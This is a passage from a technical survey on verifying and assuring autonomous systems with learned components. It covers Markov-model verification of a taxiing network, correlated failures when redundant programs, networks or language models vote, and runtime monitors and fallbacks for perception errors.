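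Three of the same researchers later examined lighting, a lasting condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the taxiway images into bright and dark ones and built a separate table for each group. TaxiNet reported the right heading band for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The table below gives the probability of failure within 40 steps for the worst permitted starting position, when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

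| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the original study's single table, which is ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one.

Persistence has little effect on the average over all runs. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average failure probability would be about 0.33, only slightly above 0.307. Failures in the dark are so common that many of the extra errors there would come after the aircraft had already failed. Persistence matters much more in a system whose errors are rare, as the example with five images shows, and errors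 in safety-critical systems are supposed to be rare.

Separate tables for light and dark capture only the persistence of errors caused by lighting. Within each table, errors are still independent from step to step, so the model does not account for a worn stretch of centre line that causes the network to make errors for several seconds.

The original taxiing model also treats errors in position and heading as independent within a single image. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) simulated correlation between such errors for an estimator that keeps a set of possible states instead of one best guess. Wrongly assuming independence made this set as much as 4.6 times larger than necessary, but it still covered the required share of the probability. The taxiing controller acts on a single reading, so it has no such margin.

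### Ranges instead of single probabilities

If the table may be wrong, an engineer can replace each probability with a range and have the model checker find the worst case. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for emergency braking in front of a stationary car.

One study divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculates a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. It then widens every interval, because detection is more likely at the near end of a bin than at the far end. The study proves that, with high probability, the resulting range contains the true probability of stopping in time. The proof requires the widening to be at least as large as the real variation within each bin, which the study estimates with a fitted curve.

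In the driving simulator CARLA, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The calculated range agreed with this result for every bin width tested, while models with a single estimated probability per bin never agreed with it. This comparison with counted failures of the whole loop is stronger evidence than a calculation alone, although it covers only one obstacle and one starting condition.

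Ranges do not automatically account for persistent errors. Suppose the range for the network with 1% errors is 0.5% to 2%. The worst-case probability of five errors in a row is then 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. With $q$ = 90%, the true figure is 0.0066, because the chance of an error just after another error lies far outside the range. The confidence intervals have a similar weakness. Cleaveland and colleagues calculated them from 181,000 images, but these came from only 500 approaches to the obstacle, so they amount to far fewer independent samples.

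### Monitors built from learned Markov models

A monitor running inside the system can also use a Markov chain. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, in which the true state follows a Markov chain but the monitor receives only noisy observations of that state. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate the probability of a safety violation within a fixed number of steps, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

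Such a model can represent errors that persist. If "low sun" is a hidden state, a few odd readings raise its estimated probability, and the monitor then predicts more errors.

The monitor learns a range for each transition probability from recorded runs, with wider ranges where data are scarce. It reports the highest risk of any model within these ranges. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true model lies within the ranges, this monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities. They also prove that the ranges converge to the true values as the number of recorded runs grows without limit, provided that the learner has the correct set of states. Neither result guarantees that the ranges contain the true values after a finite number of runs.

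The tests used simulated problems, including an aircraft landing on a runway that ground vehicles cross and a robot that must avoid another robot. In one of the robot problems, a monitor that used a single learned value for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences. The monitor that used ranges of probabilities almost always overestimated it. Two monitors that learned directly from observations, without a Markov model, were much less accurate.

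Performance got worse when the learner did not have all the relevant variables. In a version of snakes and ladders with some variables withheld, even the monitor with ranges underestimated the risk in some cases. This is the same problem as leaving the light out of the taxiing model, and it removes both guarantees. Size was a problem too. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method's output was far from that of the ideal monitor, and a model twice as large did not finish within 12 hours. For a robot problem with 2,161 states, one risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many vehicles. (The tests measured how good the risk estimates were, and no fallback acted on them.)

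### What a proof about the chain establishes

A model checker covers every path, so 0.0091 is the right answer for the published chain. Its accuracy for the aircraft depends on the table, the bands and the rules of movement. The model puts an aircraft 1.5 metres left of the line in the same state as one 1.5 metres right of it. It ignores speed, and each move shifts the aircraft by at most one whole band.

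Some conclusions do not depend on the table. If every reading is correct, the controller in the taxiing model brings the aircraft back to the centre line from all fifteen combinations of position and heading. An error in the controller's logic would have shown up here regardless of the network's accuracy. This conclusion applies to the real aircraft to the extent that the model's rules of movement do.

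Other conclusions still hold under conditions that engineers can test. Suppose it takes three wrong moves in a row to leave the taxiway. If the chance of a wrong move is at most 10% at every step, whatever happened before, the chance that three given moves are all wrong is at most 0.001. This bound requires the 10% limit to hold regardless of earlier moves, which a confusion matrix of separate images cannot show. An engineer would have to record whole runs and count how often one wrong move follows another. The engineer could then add a variable to the chain for whether the last reading was wrong, but this would double the number of states, and the confusion matrix would have to be built from consecutive images.

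## Experiments on redundant models and voting

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without communicating with each other. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, given some radar points and 15 geometric conditions, and had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

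### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running code. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages. Each of the 69 combinations received the original specification and had one attempt at writing the program. Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve produced no program, five produced one that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave wrong answers.

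On the million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases. Given how often each program failed on its own, independence predicts 115. The researchers also let every possible group of three programs vote:

| | Single programs | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
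| No failures at all | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

If the programs had failed independently, the triples would almost never have failed. A triple fails when at least two of its members fail together, and each pair of programs belongs to 46 triples. The 115.36 expected coincidences therefore give an average of 115.36 × 46 / 17,296, or about 0.3 failures per million for each triple. The observed average is more than 400 times as high.

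Much of the drop from 387 to 131 also comes from one bad program. It accounts for more than half of all failures, and the other two programs in its group usually outvote it. Without it, single programs would average 173 failures per million, and voting would remove less than a third of them.

Nearly all the remaining failures come from one group of programs. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases. Any triple that includes at least two of those 18 then fails on all 419 cases. There are 5,406 such triples, and only 46 other triples had any failures.

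The main mistake was calculating the wrong circle for two of the 15 conditions. These conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and is larger than necessary if the triangle has an obtuse angle. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a faulty program would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. This mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. A few other failures came from the specification, which does not define how to measure an angle.

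The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the circle mistake, because a program that fails on 419 cases in a million passes all 200 random tests 92% of the time.

AI wrote the programs in this experiment, but the finished programs are ordinary code with no AI running inside them. The rate of 131 failures per million therefore can't be used to estimate how often three neural networks voting in a car would fail. The reason for the coincident failures is still relevant to neural networks. Agents from different companies made the same mistake in different programming languages because the problem makes that mistake likely, which is what a high value of the difficulty function means. Networks that learn the same task from similar data can also share mistakes, but only experiments on networks can show how often.

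A single specification with one famous trap could also be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026) covers solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, written by twelve language models in five programming languages. The researchers excluded problems that were too easy or too hard and programs that failed basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs passed every test. Majority voting passed every test 90% of the time with three programs and 91% with five. These gains over a single program were 43% and 44% of the gains expected if failures were independent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, those percentages fell to 27% and 24%.

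Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, about values connected on a grid, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of these programs used the same shortcut, relying on totals such as the size of the grid and ignoring the layout.

### Cov and Cer

For learned components, a developer can calculate coverage (Cov, at least one model right) and certainty (Cer, all models right) before choosing a voter. If $S$ is the set of test inputs and $E_i$ the inputs on which model $i$ is wrong, then

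$$\text{Cov} = 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_N|}{|S|} \qquad \text{Cer} = 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_N|}{|S|}$$

The bound $\text{Cer} \le \text{reliability} \le \text{Cov}$ assumes that the voter always outputs the correct answer when all models give it, and only outputs answers that at least one model gave. Averaging violates the second condition. If one network steers two degrees too far left and another two degrees too far right, their average is correct even though both networks are wrong, so the system's reliability can exceed Cov.

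In object detection, Nagao and Machida count individual objects instead of whole images, and treat both misses and false alarms as errors. An object that only one model finds counts as recoverable, and so does a false alarm that only one model raises. To reach Cov, a voter would have to keep every correct detection made by a single model and drop every false one, which a rule that only counts votes cannot do because both have one vote.

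The experiment, from October 2026, used images from one town in the driving simulator CARLA. One system ran up to five different detectors on images from a central camera. The other ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The table also gives the mean average precision (mAP) after a vote that kept a detection if at least half the versions reported it. mAP is a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

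| Versions | Models: Cer | Models: Cov | Models: mAP after vote | Cameras: Cer | Cameras: Cov | Cameras: mAP after vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.904 | 0.580 | 0.767 | 0.845 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.932 | 0.560 | 0.739 | 0.867 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.950 | 0.609 | 0.704 | 0.886 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.956 | 0.559 | 0.687 | 0.903 | 0.374 |

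With whole inputs, an extra version can never lower Cov or raise Cer, however bad it is. A rising Cov therefore shows that a good voter could recover more, but not that the system has improved. In the camera experiment, the voted result got worse with every addition. The side cameras saw some objects in shifted positions or partly hidden, and the experiment scored their detections against the central image. A voter that first converted all detections to positions on the road might do better.

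Different models helped more, but not by much. One of the five, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 alone, better than the five-model vote and only slightly worse than the four-model vote. Nagao and Machida also tried all 35 triples from a pool of seven detectors. No triple reached 0.588 by majority vote, even though all had a Cov above 0.86. Keeping every object that any model reported did slightly better, with a best score of 0.593.

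Earlier work on image classifiers had found the same problem. N-version neural networks go back to at least 2019, when Xu and colleagues measured how many errors a set of networks shared. In 2023, Rosales and colleagues built all 364 possible triples from 14 networks and found that, with majority voting, most triples were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the networks' scores for each class gave better results, perhaps because it preserves each network's confidence in its answer. These networks are now old, but comparing a voting system with its best member is still a useful test.

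### Language models that make the same mistake

When several language models answer a question, a voter that picks the most common answer can still choose the right one if two models are wrong but give different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong models agree, using the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

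More recent results can show even higher agreement on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions (the set's Cov), but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

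In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) ran a similar comparison with nine models from seven families. In two of the three tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators served as the right answer.

| Task | Best single model | Majority of nine |
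|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The comparison slightly favours the single model, because Kohli identified the best one using the same questions as the comparison, whereas in practice someone would have to choose it in advance. Still, a panel of nine independent models with these error rates should have easily beaten every member. On the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

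Kohli summarises the dependence as an effective number of votes. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

On the first set, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A larger panel with the same correlation could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. Questions on which the human annotators disagreed accounted for only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy. The models therefore shared difficulties that people did not have, and they often reported contradictions where the annotators had found none.

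The effective number of votes is a useful summary, but it does not determine how often the system fails. For example, three models could each fail on 10% of questions, with each pair failing together on 1%, so that the correlation between any two models is zero. The majority would then fail on 3% of questions if all three models never failed together, but on only 1% if every pair failed on the same questions.

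In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that models all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true share could be anywhere between 3% and 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

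A voter that selects from the models' answers cannot solve a problem that every model gets wrong. The same limit applies to a router, which sends each question to the model that seems most suitable. In an experiment with 15 models, the best one answered 92.3% of a mixed set of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and none achieved more than a small part of that possible 4.4-point improvement. One router was a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, and it picked the same candidate every time.

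### Voting at every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive success of voting so far, in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The attempt allowed no mistakes, whereas a model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand.

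Their system treats each move as a separate task. It gives the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for one move and the resulting position. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because such answers are wrong more often. It keeps asking until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes, here three. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

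$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole task has a 99.9% chance of success. The actual run finished without an error.

Voting among copies of one model can still work because repeated samples are independent by construction once the question is fixed. Their failures coincide only because some questions are harder than others for that model. Voting therefore works if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. At a step where the right answer has probability $p = 0.4$, voting lowers accuracy to 23% with $k = 3$ and to less than 2% with $k = 10$, so one such step among the million would probably have ruined the run.

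The Towers of Hanoi apparently has no such step for this model. The moves are all much alike, and the prompt contains the strategy. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. That check could easily have missed a problematic step that occurs once in 100,000 steps, and one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

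In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of $n$ pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. They gave the model o4-mini the strategy and had it vote on every move. It solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with $n = 11$, in 16% with $n = 12$ and in none with $n = 13$, which takes only 195 moves. The model almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on every move.

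Giving the model more context fixed hard moves that extra votes could not. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead so that the consequences of a bad move could become visible. This raised the success rate for $n = 13$ from zero to 76%. The hard moves also differed considerably between models, which suggests that voting across different models might overcome them too.

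Averaging numerical answers has the same weakness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) combines 30 samples from one small model into a single rough estimate of an unknown quantity. This reduced the typical error by only 1% to 2%, whereas it would have fallen by 57% to 85% if the samples had scattered around the right value. The samples scattered around a wrong value instead, so their average was very close to that wrong value.

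### What makes versions differ

A designer who wants diverse versions can change the model, the programming language or the prompt. In the July 2026 study of generated programs, changing the model had by far the largest effect. Groups of three versions from different models realised 44% of the independent gain, compared with 27% for groups from one model. Using different languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and using different prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) also reports that giving each voter a different strategy in its prompt did not help in competition mathematics.

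Models with different names may still be closely related. In the object-detection experiment, a triple from the YOLO family had a Cov of 0.869, whereas the best mixed triple reached 0.947. Kim and colleagues found that language models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. They also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. When a panel contains many models from one family, *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes voting within each family first, since a large family may contribute little more than one independent vote.

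It is less clear whether better models are more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, even when they come from different companies. In the July 2026 study, the programs of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues compared which wrong options models chose, and the questions that good models still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. That explanation would not apply to the July 2026 study, where models wrote programs instead of choosing from a list.

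Lower correlation is also worth less than it sounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

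Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the shared errors to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. The measurements show a similar pattern. With one way of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading them, shared errors rose slightly.

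A designer can choose somewhat better panels by measuring the similarity between models directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compress together, since text with shared structure compresses better. Pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often on unrelated tests. Panels of five models chosen for having less shared structure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. This improvement is far smaller than the one that independent errors would bring.

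### Test sets without the hard inputs

All these measurements depend on which inputs the test set contains, and models tend to fail together most often on inputs that test sets lack. In the July 2026 study, failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. When Rosales and colleagues drew lines across test images, the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76% to 35%. If most networks in a panel fail on such an image, the vote will usually fail too, but the ordinary test set would miss this because it contains no such images.

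Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures that models share. Chen gave 67 models the same graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Without options, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. The multiple-choice version largely hid these failures because, with so many models and only a few options, at least one model will often pick the right answer by luck.

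Errors in the test set can make models' failures look more dependent than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was at fault. Evaluators therefore have to inspect unanimous failures before treating them as evidence of dependence.

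Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works on live data without correct answers. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The proportion of such cases is a lower bound on how often both models accept the same false claim. But the check misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim, so a low result doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

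Leaving hard inputs out of a test set distorts the estimated failure probability of a voting system much more than that of a single model. Suppose three obstacle detectors each miss 1% of ordinary obstacles and 60% of hard ones, independently of each other within each group. In traffic, 5% of obstacles are hard. A test set without hard obstacles gives a failure probability of 1% for one detector and 0.03% for the majority vote, but the figures in traffic are 4.0% and 3.3%. The test therefore underestimates the failure probability by a factor of four for the single detector and by a factor of more than a hundred for the vote.

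## Experiments on monitors and fallback components

An experiment on a monitor should measure its detection coverage and its false alarm rate. Many published scores measure something else, such as how reliably the monitor recognises unusual images. The fallback's ability to recover after an alarm must be measured separately, because without it even a monitor that catches every failure prevents no accidents.

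### How monitors work

Most monitors for learned components use one of four methods:

- Input-novelty detectors compare each input with the training data. Many use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems* points out that such a monitor can be much simpler than the primary, since it does not have to drive the car.
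- Uncertainty measures use the probabilities in the primary's output. If a sign reader gives "stop" a probability of 55% and "60" a probability of 45%, one common measure is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.
- Rule checks compare the outputs with a requirement that engineers have written down, for example that a pedestrian ten metres ahead cannot vanish between two images.
- Learned failure predictors train on records of the primary's successes and failures. The one in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) runs beside the primary, receives the same inputs and estimates how risky the primary's output is.

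### Good benchmark scores, poor coverage

Researchers often score a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the curve of coverage against false alarm rate across all alarm thresholds. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing scores 0.5, which *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* uses as its baseline.

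A deployed monitor uses one threshold, and its AUROC does not determine its coverage at that threshold. For example, two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first ranks half of the failures above every correct output and scatters the other half at random among the correct outputs, so it can catch half of the failures without any false alarms. The second ranks every failure above three-quarters of the correct outputs and below the remaining quarter, so it catches nothing until it rejects a quarter of all correct outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* therefore recommends reporting results over a range of thresholds.

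A more serious problem is that many benchmarks for novelty detectors count an alarm on any unusual input as correct, whether or not the primary failed on it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 demands are foggy, and the obstacle detector misses 40 obstacles in fog and 60 in clear weather. A monitor that recognises fog perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 on a fog benchmark, but it would catch only 40 of the detector's 100 misses, a coverage of 0.4, and 160 of its 200 alarms would be false.

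*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) compared the two ways of scoring on a small image classifier. One monitor used an autoencoder, and the other used the classifier's own internal features. The test included photographs with altered brightness, which the autoencoder was much better at recognising. When only the classifier's errors counted, the published figures imply that the autoencoder had a coverage of 57% and a false alarm rate of 45%. They imply that the other monitor had 23% for both, which is what raising alarms at random would achieve.

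*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* describes a later proposal by Guerin and co-authors to have monitors detect inputs that the model gets wrong, rather than novel ones.

Coverage measured on one source of data may not carry over to another. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* pairs a classifier that tries to recognise AI-generated images with a monitor that withholds low-probability answers. With a threshold tuned on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, the monitor withheld 97% of wrong answers on such images. On images from another generator, VQDM, it withheld only 9% of wrong answers, along with 6% of right ones.

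### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that describe the effect of a monitor on the whole system. They give every state of the system a safety score and a mission score, and add up the scores that follow a prediction. Let $R^S$ be the total safety score and $R^M$ the total mission score. Averaged over the operational profile,

$$\text{Safety gain} = E[R^S_{\text{monitored}} - R^S_{\text{unmonitored}}]$$

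$$\text{Residual hazard} = E[R^S_{\text{ideal}} - R^S_{\text{monitored}}]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = E[R^M_{\text{unmonitored}} - R^M_{\text{monitored}}]$$

"Ideal" refers to a system whose perception is always right. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the total hazard that the primary's errors create.

In the simplest scoring, each undetected failure lowers the safety score by one and each false alarm lowers the mission score by one. The three measures are then $pc$, $p(1-c)$ and $(1-p)f$ in the event tree's notation. For the obstacle detector with its original monitor, they are 0.009, 0.001 and 0.0198. The general definitions can also include harm from false alarms, which can make the safety gain negative.

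Guerin and colleagues scored two simulated systems both ways, first by the monitor's verdicts and then by what happened to the vehicle.

| System and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, errors per image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Emergency braking, accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing, verdict on each landing zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used |
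| Drone landing, zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used |

In the braking test, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in 53 simulated drives with smoke, glare and other disturbances to the image. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors on individual images and seldom raised a false alarm, but over whole drives it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. This reduction was partly due to the simulation's design, which kept the car stopped for the rest of the drive after a single false alarm. A car that could set off again would lose less availability.

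A drone had to find an emergency landing zone, and its monitor checked each candidate at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by its verdicts, but only a third when measured by the zones finally chosen. If the monitor rejects a good zone and no other is available, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

### Classifiers that withhold doubtful answers

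*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) introduced SPROUT, a monitor that combines several uncertainty measures. SPROUT withholds wrong answers rather than correcting them, because a system can usually handle a missing answer more easily than a wrong one.

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has nine types of measure. Some use the classifier's probabilities, some compare its answer with those of other classifiers, and one is an autoencoder. A second-stage model, the adjudicator, uses all the measures to decide whether to withhold the answer. For tabular data, the adjudicator is a random forest, in which 30 decision trees vote. Khokhar and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million cases from nine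 classifiers on 26 datasets, then tested it on five datasets not used in training. They repeated this with five different splits of the datasets.

Khokhar and colleagues report two figures for each test, the share of wrong answers that SPROUT withholds (its detection coverage) and the share of withheld answers that were wrong. For the obstacle detector's original monitor, these would be 0.9 and 90/288 = 0.31. They report that SPROUT withheld a significant portion of the wrong answers, and all of them in some cases. A monitor that withheld everything would also catch every error, so judging such results requires the second figure too.

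Khokhar and colleagues want others to reuse a trained adjudicator with little effort, so testing on unseen datasets is a strength. But Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitoring method may perform quite differently with another model or application. Comparing answers with other classifiers has the same weakness as voting, because all the classifiers may make the same mistake. Reusing SPROUT may save development work, but its users still need to measure coverage on their own classifier's errors.

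### Twenty-nine failures out of 31

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a rule-checking monitor on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. The rule required the detector to report a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the rule 31 times without any error signal. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives.

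The observed coverage is 93.5%, but 31 failures are a small sample. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 78.6% to 99.2%, so the monitor might miss anywhere from about one failure in a hundred to one in five. For false alarms, the interval runs from 0 to 3.6% of drives. At 3.6%, a car that met 20 such situations a day would have about five false alarms a week.

These intervals assume that future drives resemble the simulated ones and that the study counted the right failures. The same requirement defined the failures and supplied the monitor's rule, so the two were likely to agree. In one of the failures, the detector's confidence dropped over three images, but it never lost the pedestrian. Yang and Wang also give no false alarm count for the 69 difficult drives without a failure, where fog and glare would have tested the monitor harder.

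In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects that the detector had labelled as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it records where the pedestrians are, but a monitor in a real car would need a second source of perception.

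### Alarms before a robot fails

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a two-part learned failure predictor for robots that handle objects. One part estimates from the camera image whether the task is already going wrong. The other predicts how the robot's next planned movements would change the scene and estimates the risk before the robot makes them. Either part can raise the alarm.

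They score monitors by time-weighted accuracy. A failed run of length $T$ scores $1 - t/T$ if the monitor raises its first alarm at time $t$, and 0 if it raises none. The monitor's overall score is the mean of two values, the average score over failed runs and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run.

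Across four combinations of robot controller and simulated tasks, ReAP scored between 0.65 and 0.78, the highest in each case. Its balanced accuracy, the average of coverage and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.80. Other monitors tended to be either early or accurate, but not both. In one combination, Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm on average 16% of the way through a failed run, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, close to guessing. In another, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.81, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through, with missed failures counted as 100%. On three tasks with a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes.

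The simulated robots failed in 20% to 52% of runs. If a robot failed on only 1% of tasks, a monitor that caught 80% of failures and raised false alarms on 20% of successful tasks would produce 80 true and 1,980 false alarms in 10,000 tasks. The time-weighted score measures how early an alarm comes relative to the length of the run, but an alarm is useful only if the robot can still recover. An alarm halfway through a run counts as early even if the robot has already dropped the plate. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect its actions, so the results measure detection but not recovery.

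### Correct alarms and failed recoveries

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) let a fallback take control of a simulated car. They gave the car faulty route commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Their monitor simulates the consequences of each command several steps ahead. If the command would make the car unsafe or prevent it from completing its mission, the fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

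The monitor raised the success rate from 44% to 73% over 108 runs when a rule-based planner issued the commands, and from 28% to 75% over 36 runs with a learned driving policy. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults and left the rule-based planner's success rate at 44%.

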